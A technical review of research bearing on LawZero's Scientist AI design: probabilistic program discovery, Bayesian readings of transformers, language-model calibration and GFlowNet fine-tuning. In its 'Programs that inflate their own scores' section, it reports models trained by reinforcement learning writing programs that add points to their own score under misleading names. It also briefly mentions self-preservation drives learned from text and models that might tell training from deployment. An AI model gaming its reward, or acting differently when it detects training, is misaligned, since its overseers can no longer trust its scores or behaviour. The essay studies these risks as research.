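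Wahl, Schenk and colleagues face this issue in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026). Their method, ModelSMC, evolves a population of scientific simulators that can run to hundreds of lines. They prove that an idealised version converges to the right posterior as the population grows. The proof assumes exact likelihoods, bounded weights, proposals that follow the prior, and a model that can propose every theory that should have some probability. The guarantee does not carry over to the working system, because the language model sees feedback on how earlier simulators performed, yet the system weights simulators by likelihood alone.

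Dividing by the proposal's probability would fix the double counting, but that probability can be hard to compute. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of code, and *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that many different strings can implement the same program. The probability of proposing a theory is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that implement it, much as a GFlowNet has to account for every route to the same graph.

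### Programs that inflate their own scores

A more serious problem arises when developers train a language model to write programs with high likelihoods. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026). Each program had to explain three yes-or-no outcomes, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to them. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a program that defines a valid probability distribution cannot earn a reward above zero.

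By the fifth training step of both runs, the researchers had found programs whose probabilities for the eight possible outcomes did not sum to 1. Some programs reached the researchers' reward cap of 20. The high-scoring programs contained a line that added points directly to the score, sometimes under a name such as "regulariser". Only 106 of about 34,600 working programs earned a positive reward, but reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest. A few inflated scores can also ruin a posterior. If the program for T2 multiplied its score by 1,000, it would receive 99.9% of the weight and the pump's forecast would fall to 0.2.

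Karwowski and colleagues, who cite Scientist AI as part of their motivation, designed a restricted language to prevent this. A program must observe each data point exactly once and cannot change its score in any other way. They proved that the probabilities such a program assigns to all possible datasets sum to 1. A practical checker based on these rules rejected all 20 exploits in their test set. The restriction excludes some legitimate models, but 62% of 1,163 existing models in Stan, a popular statistical language, needed at most minor changes. The researchers estimate that this share would rise to about 80% if modellers replaced priors that do not sum to 1 and the language gained a built-in way to mix distributions.

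The proof guarantees that a program's probabilities are calculated correctly, but not that its theory is good. A program that copies the pump's log into its code and gives the log a probability of 1 obeys every rule. Only a prior that penalises long programs, or a test on new data, will count against it.

### What programs leave out

Programs are appealing because people can read, run and modify them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls probabilistic programming a natural language for automated science, partly because a researcher can change one mechanism and simulate the result. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) notes that a neural network could fit the same data, but people could learn little from its weights about the structure behind the data. However, a simulator of several hundred lines is hard to audit, and the inflated scores above show that the labels in a program can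 be misleading.

Scoring programs also takes a lot of computation, because each one with unknown constants or hidden events needs its own round of inference. ModelSMC saves time by using TabPFN to estimate likelihoods from simulated data, but this adds another approximation. Some programs never finish running. *Stochastic Summaries* notes that such programs can make inference impossible, and therefore restricts its language to a better-behaved class of programs.

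For many questions, nobody can write down the likelihood. Piriyakulkij and colleagues faced this problem with a shopping assistant that asks customers questions to work out which product they want. A Python program cannot generally calculate how well an answer fits a particular shampoo, so the system gets the probability from a language model. Bayes' rule still combines these probabilities correctly, but their accuracy depends on how well the language model estimates them. Forecasts of harm often involve what people will believe or do, so many will have the same weakness.

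### Programs compared with statements

Bengio and colleagues define theories of the world as programs, but their Predictor doesn't have to write one out. The Explainer proposes statements in ordinary language, optionally with a graph of how they depend on one another. The system then uses the Predictor's probabilities to sample which statements are true, and averages the resulting answers. This procedure amounts to a small probabilistic program whose probabilities all come from a neural network.

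Using statements lets the system reason about subjects for which no simulator exists. It also makes omissions less damaging. If the Explainer mentions only the faulty sensor, the system still has to consider the case in which the sensor is fine, where a burst has a probability of 0.75. The forecast is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.475, which is correct even though the Explainer didn't mention a cracked casing. In a pool of programs, a cracked casing that no program mentions has a probability of zero.

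However, the figure of 0.75 comes directly from the network. If the network leaves out cracked casings and includes only a blocked outlet, it outputs 0.6, the forecast drops to 0.40, and the restart goes ahead. Importance sampling with programs has a safeguard here, because running the program gives a likelihood that does not depend on the network that proposed it. When the Predictor supplies both the explanation's probability and the answer that follows from it, an auditor can check whether the numbers are consistent, but they can be consistent and still be wrong.

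The two approaches can work together, since contextualization already treats the output of an executed computation as a fact. A scaffold could run a probabilistic program wherever a trusted simulator exists and include the result in its query to the Predictor. For the pump, the fact would be that the four-line program gives a forecast of 0.475. The Predictor would still have to assess whether the program lists the right three faults.

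## Starting from an ordinary language model

The Predictor has to give a probability to any statement in ordinary language, and language models already assign probabilities to text. Their training also minimizes the same logarithmic loss that pushes prior-fitted networks towards the posterior predictive. If next-token training produces an approximate Bayesian predictor, developers could adapt an existing model instead of training a new one.

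### Inferring the source of a text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that next-token training teaches a model to infer the hidden concept behind a text. In its account, every training document has such a concept, such as the pattern of an online biography, which usually goes from a name to a nationality and then an occupation. Inferring the concept from the start of a document helps the model predict the rest. This is Bayes' rule with concepts in place of theories. The prior is how common each concept is in the training data, the evidence is the text so far, and the probability of the next word is an average over the concepts that remain plausible.

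This would explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

Such a prompt is unusual, because biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Each join between examples can therefore count as evidence against the right concept. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by a factor of 5, and each join counts against it by a factor of 2. Each example then multiplies the odds by 2.5, so four examples raise even odds to about 39 to 1. If each join instead counted against it by a factor of 10, the odds would halve with each example. Xie and colleagues prove that when the evidence from the examples outweighs the evidence from the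 joins, the model's top answer becomes the right one as examples accumulate.

The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the right concept was in that distribution. It also covers only which answer the model ranks first, so a model could rank "Polish" first and still give it much too high a probability, which would be a serious fault in a guardrail.

In experiments with small networks and artificial documents built from five concepts, accuracy improved with more and longer examples. Networks trained on a single concept did not learn in context, and networks trained on all five failed on concepts absent from their training data. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the order contained no information about the task.

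### Transformers compared with exact answers

Later experiments checked the probabilities themselves, using problems with a known posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) describes a task in which a random rule pairs 20 inputs one-to-one with 20 outputs. After five pairs, a new input is equally likely to go with any of the 15 remaining outputs. The transformer trained on only 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible rules, so it could not have memorized them all. On new rules, the KL divergence of its predictions from the exact posterior averaged 0.0008 nats. On a second task, which involved tracking a hidden state that changed over time, the average was 0.0001 nats.

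Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, showed that transformers also learn the prior. They trained one network on flips of coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on flips of coins with any bias. After ten heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives another head a probability of 0.80 under the first prior and 0.92 under the second. For coins of the first kind, exact calculation shows that using the first prior instead of the second lowers the total loss over 256 flips by 2.290 bits. The network trained on those coins had a loss 2.293 bits lower than the other network's.

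Hidden structure was harder to learn. In one test, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a method that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with four times as much training nearly matched exact Bayes, losing 0.040 bits per prediction relative to a forecaster who knew the source, while exact Bayes lost 0.038.

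The networks also reproduced the mistakes of Bayesian inference. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences with a fixed code, then relabelled the symbols. Exact Bayes, which still assumed the old code, lost 2.30 bits per prediction after 1,024 symbols, and the transformer lost 2.31. More data would not have helped either much, because the true source was outside the prior.

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) show in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* how a transformer's layers can compute a posterior mean and variance step by step. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes a comparison by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often matched or approached standard Bayesian methods, even on data unlike their training data.

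It is therefore reasonable to believe that transformers can do Bayesian inference about a source. But these networks were all trained on many sources, each newly drawn from a prior, whereas a language model is trained on many documents that all come from the same world. The training loss rewards it for inferring what kind of document it is reading. Facts that all documents share, such as whether a compound is poisonous, go into the weights, and the argument does not imply that the network keeps a posterior over them. Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim it does. Scientist AI needs this kind of posterior, because its dataset D is the whole training corpus and its theories are about the world.

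A language model might partly compensate by learning patterns that hold across many facts. If claims found in only two obscure sources often turn out to be wrong, it could learn to give such claims less weight. Experiments would be needed to measure how well this works.

### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests commercial and open language models for the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads once. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3. The forecaster then imagines that flip before predicting the one after it. An imagined head, with probability 2/3, raises the forecast to 3/4, and an imagined tail lowers it to 1/2. The average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, the same as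 before. The martingale property requires this because imagined flips contain no information about the coin, so they should not change the forecast on average. If an imagined head raised the forecast to 0.85, the average would be 0.73, and the forecaster would have become more confident of heads because of data it had made up.

The property matters whenever a model fills in missing data. Falck and colleagues describe a drug trial with results from 50 of its 100 patients. The company uses a language model to generate the other 50 results and decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model lacks the property, its forecast for a patient can depend on how many other patients' results it generates first.

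The researchers gave models sequences of yes-or-no outcomes, sequences of numbers from a bell curve, and written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They had each model continue the data many times and compared its continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model. Most models passed when they were given 50 yes-or-no outcomes and continued for 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when the continuations were 100 outcomes long. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on bell-curve data. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on the patient records, and both failed.

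In Bayesian inference, uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as data accumulate. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to that rate. On the yes-or-no data, GPT-3 also did better than its successors, possibly because OpenAI trained the later models to follow instructions.

The long continuations are weaker evidence than they look. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong is 22% within 25 steps and 63% within 100. More fundamentally, a Bayesian who suspected that the coin was wearing out would also fail the test. The order of a list often matters in ordinary text, so a model's prediction might be sensible for documents but poor for coins. The results show that order affects these models' predictions even when it is irrelevant, but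 they do not rule out every Bayesian account of what the models are doing.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that the failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction and examines how much they reduce predictive accuracy, which seems the more useful question for a builder. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's own successive answers, without assuming that order is irrelevant. Training on simulated posteriors does not guarantee consistency either. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) found that models for tables trained this way violate a related condition.

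Similarly, the Predictor should give the same answer whether it answers a question directly or averages over latent statements from the Explainer. If the direct forecast for the pump were 0.475 and the average were 0.38, the choice of method would determine whether the restart was allowed. Bengio and colleagues intend training to remove such inconsistencies, whereas ordinary next-token training has no term that does so.

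### Probable text and probable truth

A language model's probabilities also describe something different from the Predictor's. As LawZero points out, they measure how likely one sequence of words is to follow another. "The pump has stopped" and "Pump 3 is no longer running" may report the same fact, but if one had a probability of 0.9 as the continuation of a text, the other could have at most 0.1, whereas both could have a probability of 0.99 as claims about the world.

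One way round this is to ask the model whether a claim is true and use the probability it assigns to its answer. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a set of exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

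Rewarding a model for correct answers can damage its calibration. Suppose a model correctly assigns one answer a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. If it samples answers in those proportions, it is right 58% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on the first answer, whereas log loss favours leaving it at 70%.

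Judging a bare claim is harder than answering an exam question that lists the possible answers. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. It proposes comparing the probability of the same words after an instruction to write something factual and after an instruction to write something false. If the words are four times as probable after the factual instruction, Bayes' rule with an even prior gives the claim an 80% chance of being true. Whatever makes the wording common or rare affects both probabilities and tends to cancel out.

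The table gives averages over the eight languages. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. The ranking score is the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Method | Calibration error | Ranking score | Brier score |
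|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.129 | 0.567 | 0.264 |
| Probability of answering "true" | 0.339 | 0.591 | 0.379 |
| "True" compared with "false" | 0.206 | 0.694 | 0.269 |
| Factual compared with false instruction | 0.115 | 0.689 | 0.241 |

The contrast between instructions was the only one of the ten methods tested to get a better Brier score than a constant answer of 50%, and the margin was small. Some of the other methods produce scores that were never meant as probabilities, which puts them at a disadvantage in this comparison. In Hindi the contrast method had a calibration error of only 0.060, but its Brier score was 0.248, which suggests that it gave nearly every claim a probability of roughly 50%. The method also divides its evidence by the length of the claim, which moves answers towards 50%. For a claim of ten tokens, the 80% above becomes about 53%. These numbers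 would give a guardrail very little information about which claims were true.

Forecasting tests avoid the problem that a model may have memorized the answers. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model in its ForecastBench test had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, did better, at 0.081. A linear projection at the time had the best language models matching superforecasters in about November 2026. Language models can therefore produce useful probabilities about the world, at least for the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments.

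But these probabilities can be fragile. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from four families about true statements, such as that Surat is in India. They then repeated the questions after a list of 100 invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction generally had less effect.

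In-context inference is a plausible explanation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a prompt to a large model as evidence about latent concepts. A prompt with a hundred statements about places that do not exist is good evidence that the document is unreliable about geography, but it gives no evidence about where Surat is. A model may therefore do Bayesian inference quite well and still fail, because it is inferring the source of the text when the question is about the world.

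### A fresh network or a pretrained one

Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model. They say the guarantees depend on training with contextualized data, which has labels that distinguish facts from claims. A pretrained network has learned from a vast amount of text without those labels. If it has learned to treat "true" as meaning "what a reliable-sounding document would say", later training has to undo that meaning as well as teach a new one.

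A pretrained network may also have picked up human drives, such as self-preservation, from the text it learned to imitate. LawZero cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to show it. The design would train a new Predictor only to forecast such behaviour, not to produce it. Older models could still influence the Predictor, because contextualizing a whole corpus would probably require a language model, whose biases could reach the Predictor through the data.

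The safety argument is another reason to start from scratch. It depends on very few randomly initialized networks having the coordinated pattern of errors needed to cause serious harm, and on training doing little to favor those networks. Pretraining changes the starting point, so the assumption that such networks are rare may not hold. Bengio and colleagues add that a fresh network can start with probabilities near 50%, far from the very low estimates of harm that would let a dangerous action through. But a guardrail that blocks answers based on added risk would release everything if the network gave harm a 50% chance whether or not the system released the answer, because the predicted added risk would be zero.

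Training from scratch gives up the knowledge and skill that pretraining provides. Bengio and colleagues argue that the design loses no predictive power in principle, because contextualization adds information to the text and removes none. One can get a language model's output by querying the Predictor, for each possible next token, about whether the text continues with that token. They say that the same architecture, data and computation should be enough, but they have not tested this.

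The construction works logically, provided that the records keep the original wording, but it is a weaker guide to how much computation the Predictor would need. A language model scores its whole vocabulary in a single pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the Predictor would need 100,000 queries to do the same, or about 17 to sample one token by halving the remaining vocabulary with each query. Training could also be slower, because a language model has something to predict at every token of a document, while a true-or-false query provides only one answer to learn from. Contextualizing the corpus and scoring the Explainer's latent statements take additional computation. Engineering might recover much of this, but no experiment currently supports the claim of equal computation.

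Even an equally good fit to the data would not guarantee equal ability. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on new text, but their accuracy at learning in context was 81% and 85%. An older type of network, the LSTM, had a slightly higher loss but reached 96%. The claim also covers only next-token prediction. The strongest current models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a Predictor that matched a pretrained model could still be much less capable than they are.

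Adapting a pretrained model takes much less computation than training one from scratch, and Bengio and colleagues allow it as an experiment. They suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained model on contextualized data with the new objective could provide evidence about the method's safety and accuracy. The results would need careful interpretation, because any good reasoning or deceptive behavior in the adapted model might come from its pretraining. A cleaner comparison would train two small models from scratch on the same documents with the same amount of computation, one on raw text and the other on contextualized records. Testing both on next-word prediction, and on claims whose truth the documents leave in dispute, would show what the change of data and objective improves and what it makes worse.

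## Scaling explanation samplers to large language models

The Explainer in the Scientist AI design has to propose explanations in words, such as the proof sketch that Bengio and colleagues give as an example. The Predictor could estimate directly whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, but a good sketch might justify much more confidence. GFlowNet training suits the Explainer because it encourages varied explanations. Since the 2023 experiments with GPT-J, researchers have used similar losses on models of up to 235 billion parameters, mostly to solve problems in mathematics and programming.

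### Matching rewards instead of maximizing them

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to solve such problems. The model writes several responses to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful responses more probable. The standard methods are PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares each response with others to the same problem. Both methods maximize the average reward, and a model can do this by repeating one approach that works.

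Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, gave the model a target distribution instead. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to response y for problem x, and let r(x, y) be the reward. The trained model π should satisfy

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities for problem x sum to 1, and β sets how much the reward counts. Zhu and colleagues used β = 15, which multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 3.3 million if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two correct responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model, so an unusual line of reasoning remains possible if it reaches the right answer.

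The loss is a version of trajectory balance with no backward probabilities, because there is only one way to write each response:

Loss = w × [log Z(x) + (1/|y|) log π(y | x) − β r̂(x, y) − (1/|y|) log π_ref(y | x)]².

A small extra network estimates log Z(x) from the model's internal representation of the problem. The other new symbols adjust for long responses and fast training. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, of which there can be about 8,000. This sum made gradients explode, so Zhu and colleagues divide it by the response's length, |y|. They rescale the rewards within each group of eight responses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to get r̂. The weight w corrects for responses that a slightly older version of the model wrote, and the software limits its size. Without w, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

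Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with three reward maximizers, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the smaller model's average accuracy was 35.6% with FlowRL, 32.5% with GRPO and 32.0% with PPO. The larger model's was 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. On one set of contest problems, however, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and at least 63% with each of the other methods.

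For programming, FlowRL trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already had some skill at reasoning. The model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site that uses a chess-like rating scale, rose from 887 to 1,549, compared with 1,403 for PPO and 1,314 for GRPO. On two other coding tests, FlowRL beat PPO by 2.3 and 1.0 percentage points.

### Why the learned partition function failed

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the method in *GFlowRL* and traced most of its problems to the network that estimates Z. This network starts with random weights and has a few hundred training steps to learn a complicated function of the problem, so its output is close to arbitrary for most of training. The language model has the same number of steps, but it starts with billions of trained weights and needs only a slight adjustment.

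To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the network's output with random noise that had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.19% accuracy with noise and 35.61% with the network. The network also made training unstable. In the logs of one FlowRL run, the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, while under GRPO and GFlowRL it never exceeded 6.2. The software rescales any gradient with a norm above 1, which may be why FlowRL still learned, but rescaling such a large gradient leaves very little of the ordinary responses' contribution to the batch.

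The noise experiment cannot show whether the Z network had learned Z. When a model trains on its own responses, adding any constant to log Z(x) leaves the average update unchanged, because making some responses more probable must make others less so. Length normalization and reused responses make this only approximately true. Even a perfect Z network would therefore have done little except reduce the variation between updates. The experiment does show that a builder can manage without the network, at least for the smaller model.

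The result was different for the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, where noise scored 44.73% and the learned network 48.39%. At 7 billion parameters, a variant labelled "ConstantLogZ" scored only 25.3%. This is unexplained, since by the argument above a constant should do no worse than noise.

A good estimate of Z would be useful because Z indicates how hard a problem is for the original model. If that model solves the problem with probability p, and rewards are 1 or 0, then Z(x) = 1 − p + p × e^β. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) derives a related link between the learned partition function and the model's accuracy during training, and uses the network's output to pick problems of a suitable difficulty, which makes training more efficient. This suggests that the network can learn something about Z, even if the policy update makes little use of it.

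### An average in place of a network

GFlowRL estimates log Z from responses that training has to generate anyway. For each problem the model writes 16 responses, and the software calculates

β r(x, y) + log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x)

for each one. If the model has reached its target, all 16 values equal log Z(x). If it hasn't, the software uses their average as the estimate.

This average is the ELBO, so it tends to be too low until training is complete. In the pump example, the true Z is 0.2, but a sampler that proposed the three faults with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 would give an average log corresponding to Z = 0.186. The error is nearly harmless in GFlowRL for the same reason the noise was.

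An error in log Z would matter more for a sampler that also trained on theories from other sources, because the error would no longer cancel out of the average update. The model's own 16 samples per problem are a poor substitute for outside theories, since an explanation it produces once in a thousand tries appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16.

Fawkes and Hartford (2026) offer a partial remedy in *f-Trajectory Balance*. They derive a family of losses that behave like divergences other than the reverse KL, including some that encourage wider coverage. These losses keep the same optimum when the samples come from another source. Fawkes and Hartford tested them on molecule design and on tuning language models with slightly outdated samples. A loss that favours coverage can make a model keep explanations it has found, but the model still needs a way to find them.

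GFlowRL also limits how much a single response can change the model by clipping the part of the bracketed error that comes from the older version of the model. The clipping range is wider on one side than the other. Average accuracy at 7 billion parameters was 40.9% with clipping and 37.0% without.

### Up to 235 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues tested GFlowRL on the two Qwen2.5 models and on two newer mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their weights for each token. The larger mixture-of-experts model has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token. Models of this type are harder to train by reinforcement learning because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can use different weights. The table gives average accuracy on the same six sets of mathematics problems.

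| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| 32 billion | 22.7% | 38.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | 74.5% | 75.8% | Failed | 78.3% |
| 235 billion, mixture of experts | 81.3% | 82.4% | Failed | 83.4% |

Most importantly, GFlowRL trained stably on both mixture-of-experts models, where FlowRL never converged. Liu and colleagues reused the smaller model's settings on the larger one. They had enough computing power to train the larger model with GFlowRL for only 30 steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, and accuracy was still rising when they stopped.

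The size of GFlowRL's lead is less certain. On the first two models, the scores for GRPO and FlowRL are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published, which came from runs with eight responses per problem. GFlowRL's settings specify 16, so some of its lead may come from the extra responses. On the largest model, GFlowRL leads GRPO by about one percentage point.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2,048. DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting model on the same problems with a variant of GRPO, reached 1,936. The paper also compares the two on 408 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The GFlowRL model solved 108 problems that DeepCoder did not, and DeepCoder solved 2 that the GFlowRL model did not. Variety is especially useful when a model has several attempts, because only one has to succeed.

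### A posterior over responses

The target distribution in these papers has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model π_ref as the prior and exp(βr) in place of the likelihood. When β is large, the target is close to the original model's distribution over outputs, conditioned on the answer being right. This is a posterior over a language model's outputs, whereas Scientist AI requires a posterior over theories of the world.

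Suppose the engineer asks a model trained this way which fault stopped the pump. Someone has to know the answer to reward a response. If an inspection has found a faulty sensor, the target puts almost all its probability on responses that name T2, and the forecast of a burst is 0.2. If nobody has opened the pump, there is no reward and so no target. Bayes' rule still works in this case because it needs only a likelihood, but neither paper attempts to supply one.

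Younsi, Abubaker and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Diverse LLM Mathematical Reasoning via Automated PRM-Guided GFlowNets*, made the reward more detailed by training a second model to score each step of a solution, so that the GFlowNet could build solutions one step at a time. On the hardest problems in a standard collection, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 14.5% before training, 15.3% with PPO and 17.1% with the GFlowNet. To obtain the step scores, the researchers had a model complete the solution 96 times from a given step and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Others could repeat this in any field with known answers. However, a wrong step can still score well if the model tends to recover from it.

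*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "posterior". Its model reasons in latent variables, which are lists of numbers that it never turns into words, and the target favours reasoning that leads to a good answer in few steps. Compared with strong methods of the same kind, it raised accuracy by 9.5% and shortened the reasoning by 27.2% on average. The target favours short reasoning to save computation, whereas a Bayesian prior favours short theories because they are simpler. People also can't read the latent variables, so the method is a poor fit for an Explainer whose statements are supposed to be open to inspection.

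Even the narrower target is only approximate, because the changes that make training stable also alter what the model learns. Length normalization is the clearest example. Suppose the original model gives 5% of its probability to correct responses of 1,000 tokens, 5% to correct responses of 2,000 tokens, and the rest to wrong answers. Reweighting by correctness should leave the two groups of correct responses equally probable, but the formula that Liu and colleagues derive for a perfectly trained model gives the longer responses 80% and the shorter ones 20%. They argue that the effect is mild because responses to the same problem usually have similar lengths. With lengths of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, the split is only about 55 to 45. But explanations of real events could vary much more in length, and that shouldn't affect a forecast.

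In FlowRL, rescaling the rewards makes the target depend on the model's current ability. When one response in eight is correct, its rescaled reward is about 3 higher than that of a wrong response. When four in eight are correct, the difference is about 2. The evidence for the same correct answer therefore counts for less as the model improves.

The choice of β also departs from Bayesian inference, in which the likelihood fixes the strength of the evidence. Zhu and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 15 and 30 and chose 15, which gave the best accuracy.

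Liu and colleagues prove that, without length normalization, a model samples from the intended distribution if it has zero loss and no longer changes during training. Clipping does not move this fixed point, because there is no error to clip there. However, they say the proof does not guarantee that training will reach it. The clipping experiment suggests that training did not stay close to it, because removing the limit made a difference. Small errors would not have been clipped in the first place.

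The October 2026 analysis by Hu and colleagues, which gave the bound involving coverage, also relates the sampler's error to the size of the gradient. If the gradient is near zero, the sampler is near its target, apart from an error that depends on what the network can represent. This result applies to the average gradient, but the published figures for FlowRL and GFlowRL come from individual batches and include too much random variation to show how close either model came to its target.

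### Accuracy and variety are poor substitutes

Mathematics scores do not measure how closely a model matches its target distribution. Liu and colleagues checked this directly in an artificial test whose target had three separate peaks in a 100-dimensional space. After 500 steps, FlowRL's samples were spread almost evenly and missed the peaks' structure. GRPO had collapsed onto one peak, while GFlowRL covered several. FlowRL had still beaten GRPO in mathematics after a similar amount of training, so its higher scores there may not have come from matching the target closely.

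Variety is not a reliable guide either, because a posterior should be varied only when the evidence leaves several theories open. A language model rated the variety of each method's solutions from 1 to 5, and gave GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. This difference is large, and useful to anyone who wants several approaches to a problem.

A sampler that produces varied explanations could still make a good Explainer. It does not have to sample them in exact proportion to their probabilities if another part of the system can weight them correctly, as importance weights do in sequential Monte Carlo. For this purpose, GFlowRL's main advantage over GRPO is that it is less likely to miss an explanation. The Predictor would still have to supply accurate probabilities, and these experiments do not train a network to do that.

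### How far this is from frontier training

FlowRL used 8 graphics processors for the 7-billion-parameter model and 32 for the larger one. The largest GFlowRL run used 64. It trained for 30 steps, each with 128 problems and 16 responses per problem, for a total of about 61,000 responses. Responses were limited to roughly 32,000 tokens, so the model trained on at most about 2 billion tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, generating and learning from that much text takes about 4 × 10^20 arithmetic operations.

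The leading companies do not publish the size or training computation of their current models, so an exact comparison with the frontier is impossible, but an older model allows a conservative one. Meta reported using up to 16,000 processors and about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. That is 250 times as many processors and almost 100,000 times as much computation as the GFlowRL run used.

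The gap is larger than the parameter counts suggest. GFlowRL started with a 235-billion-parameter model that other developers had already pretrained and that already solved 81% of the test problems. The experiment shows that a GFlowNet loss can adjust a large model over a short period. Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor from random weights, and nobody has shown that a loss of this kind, or the rest of their objective, works at the scale of pretraining.

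The methods that more plausibly approximate a posterior use much smaller models. The largest TabPFN has about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest GFlowRL model.

### LawZero's results and resources

LawZero's research page features three papers, none of which reports a trained Predictor or Explainer. Two are the 2025 paper on the risks of agents and the non-technical overview of Scientist AI. The third describes experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the models' internal activations during one sentence, either by switching some of them off or by adding random noise. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, the models often answered perfectly. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

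This matters for safety because developers sometimes switch off activations during training and add noise during use. A model that can distinguish the two might be able to tell whether it is in training, regardless of its input text. That would be useful to know before training a Predictor, but the finding concerns the kind of model that LawZero hopes to replace.

LawZero's resources have grown much faster than its published results. It started in June 2025 with US$30 million. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* later put the total at more than US$35 million, including a grant of undisclosed size for new benchmarks and algorithms. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero did not disclose the amount of computing power, so outsiders cannot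 tell how large a Predictor the donation would support.

The biggest commitment came on 16 September, when LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026), the money will help set up an office in Berlin and a partnership for computing infrastructure in Canada. The funding is enough for serious experiments with models trained from scratch, including the comparison between raw and contextualized text that the design most needs. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

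## Testing the posterior and the calibration of its answers

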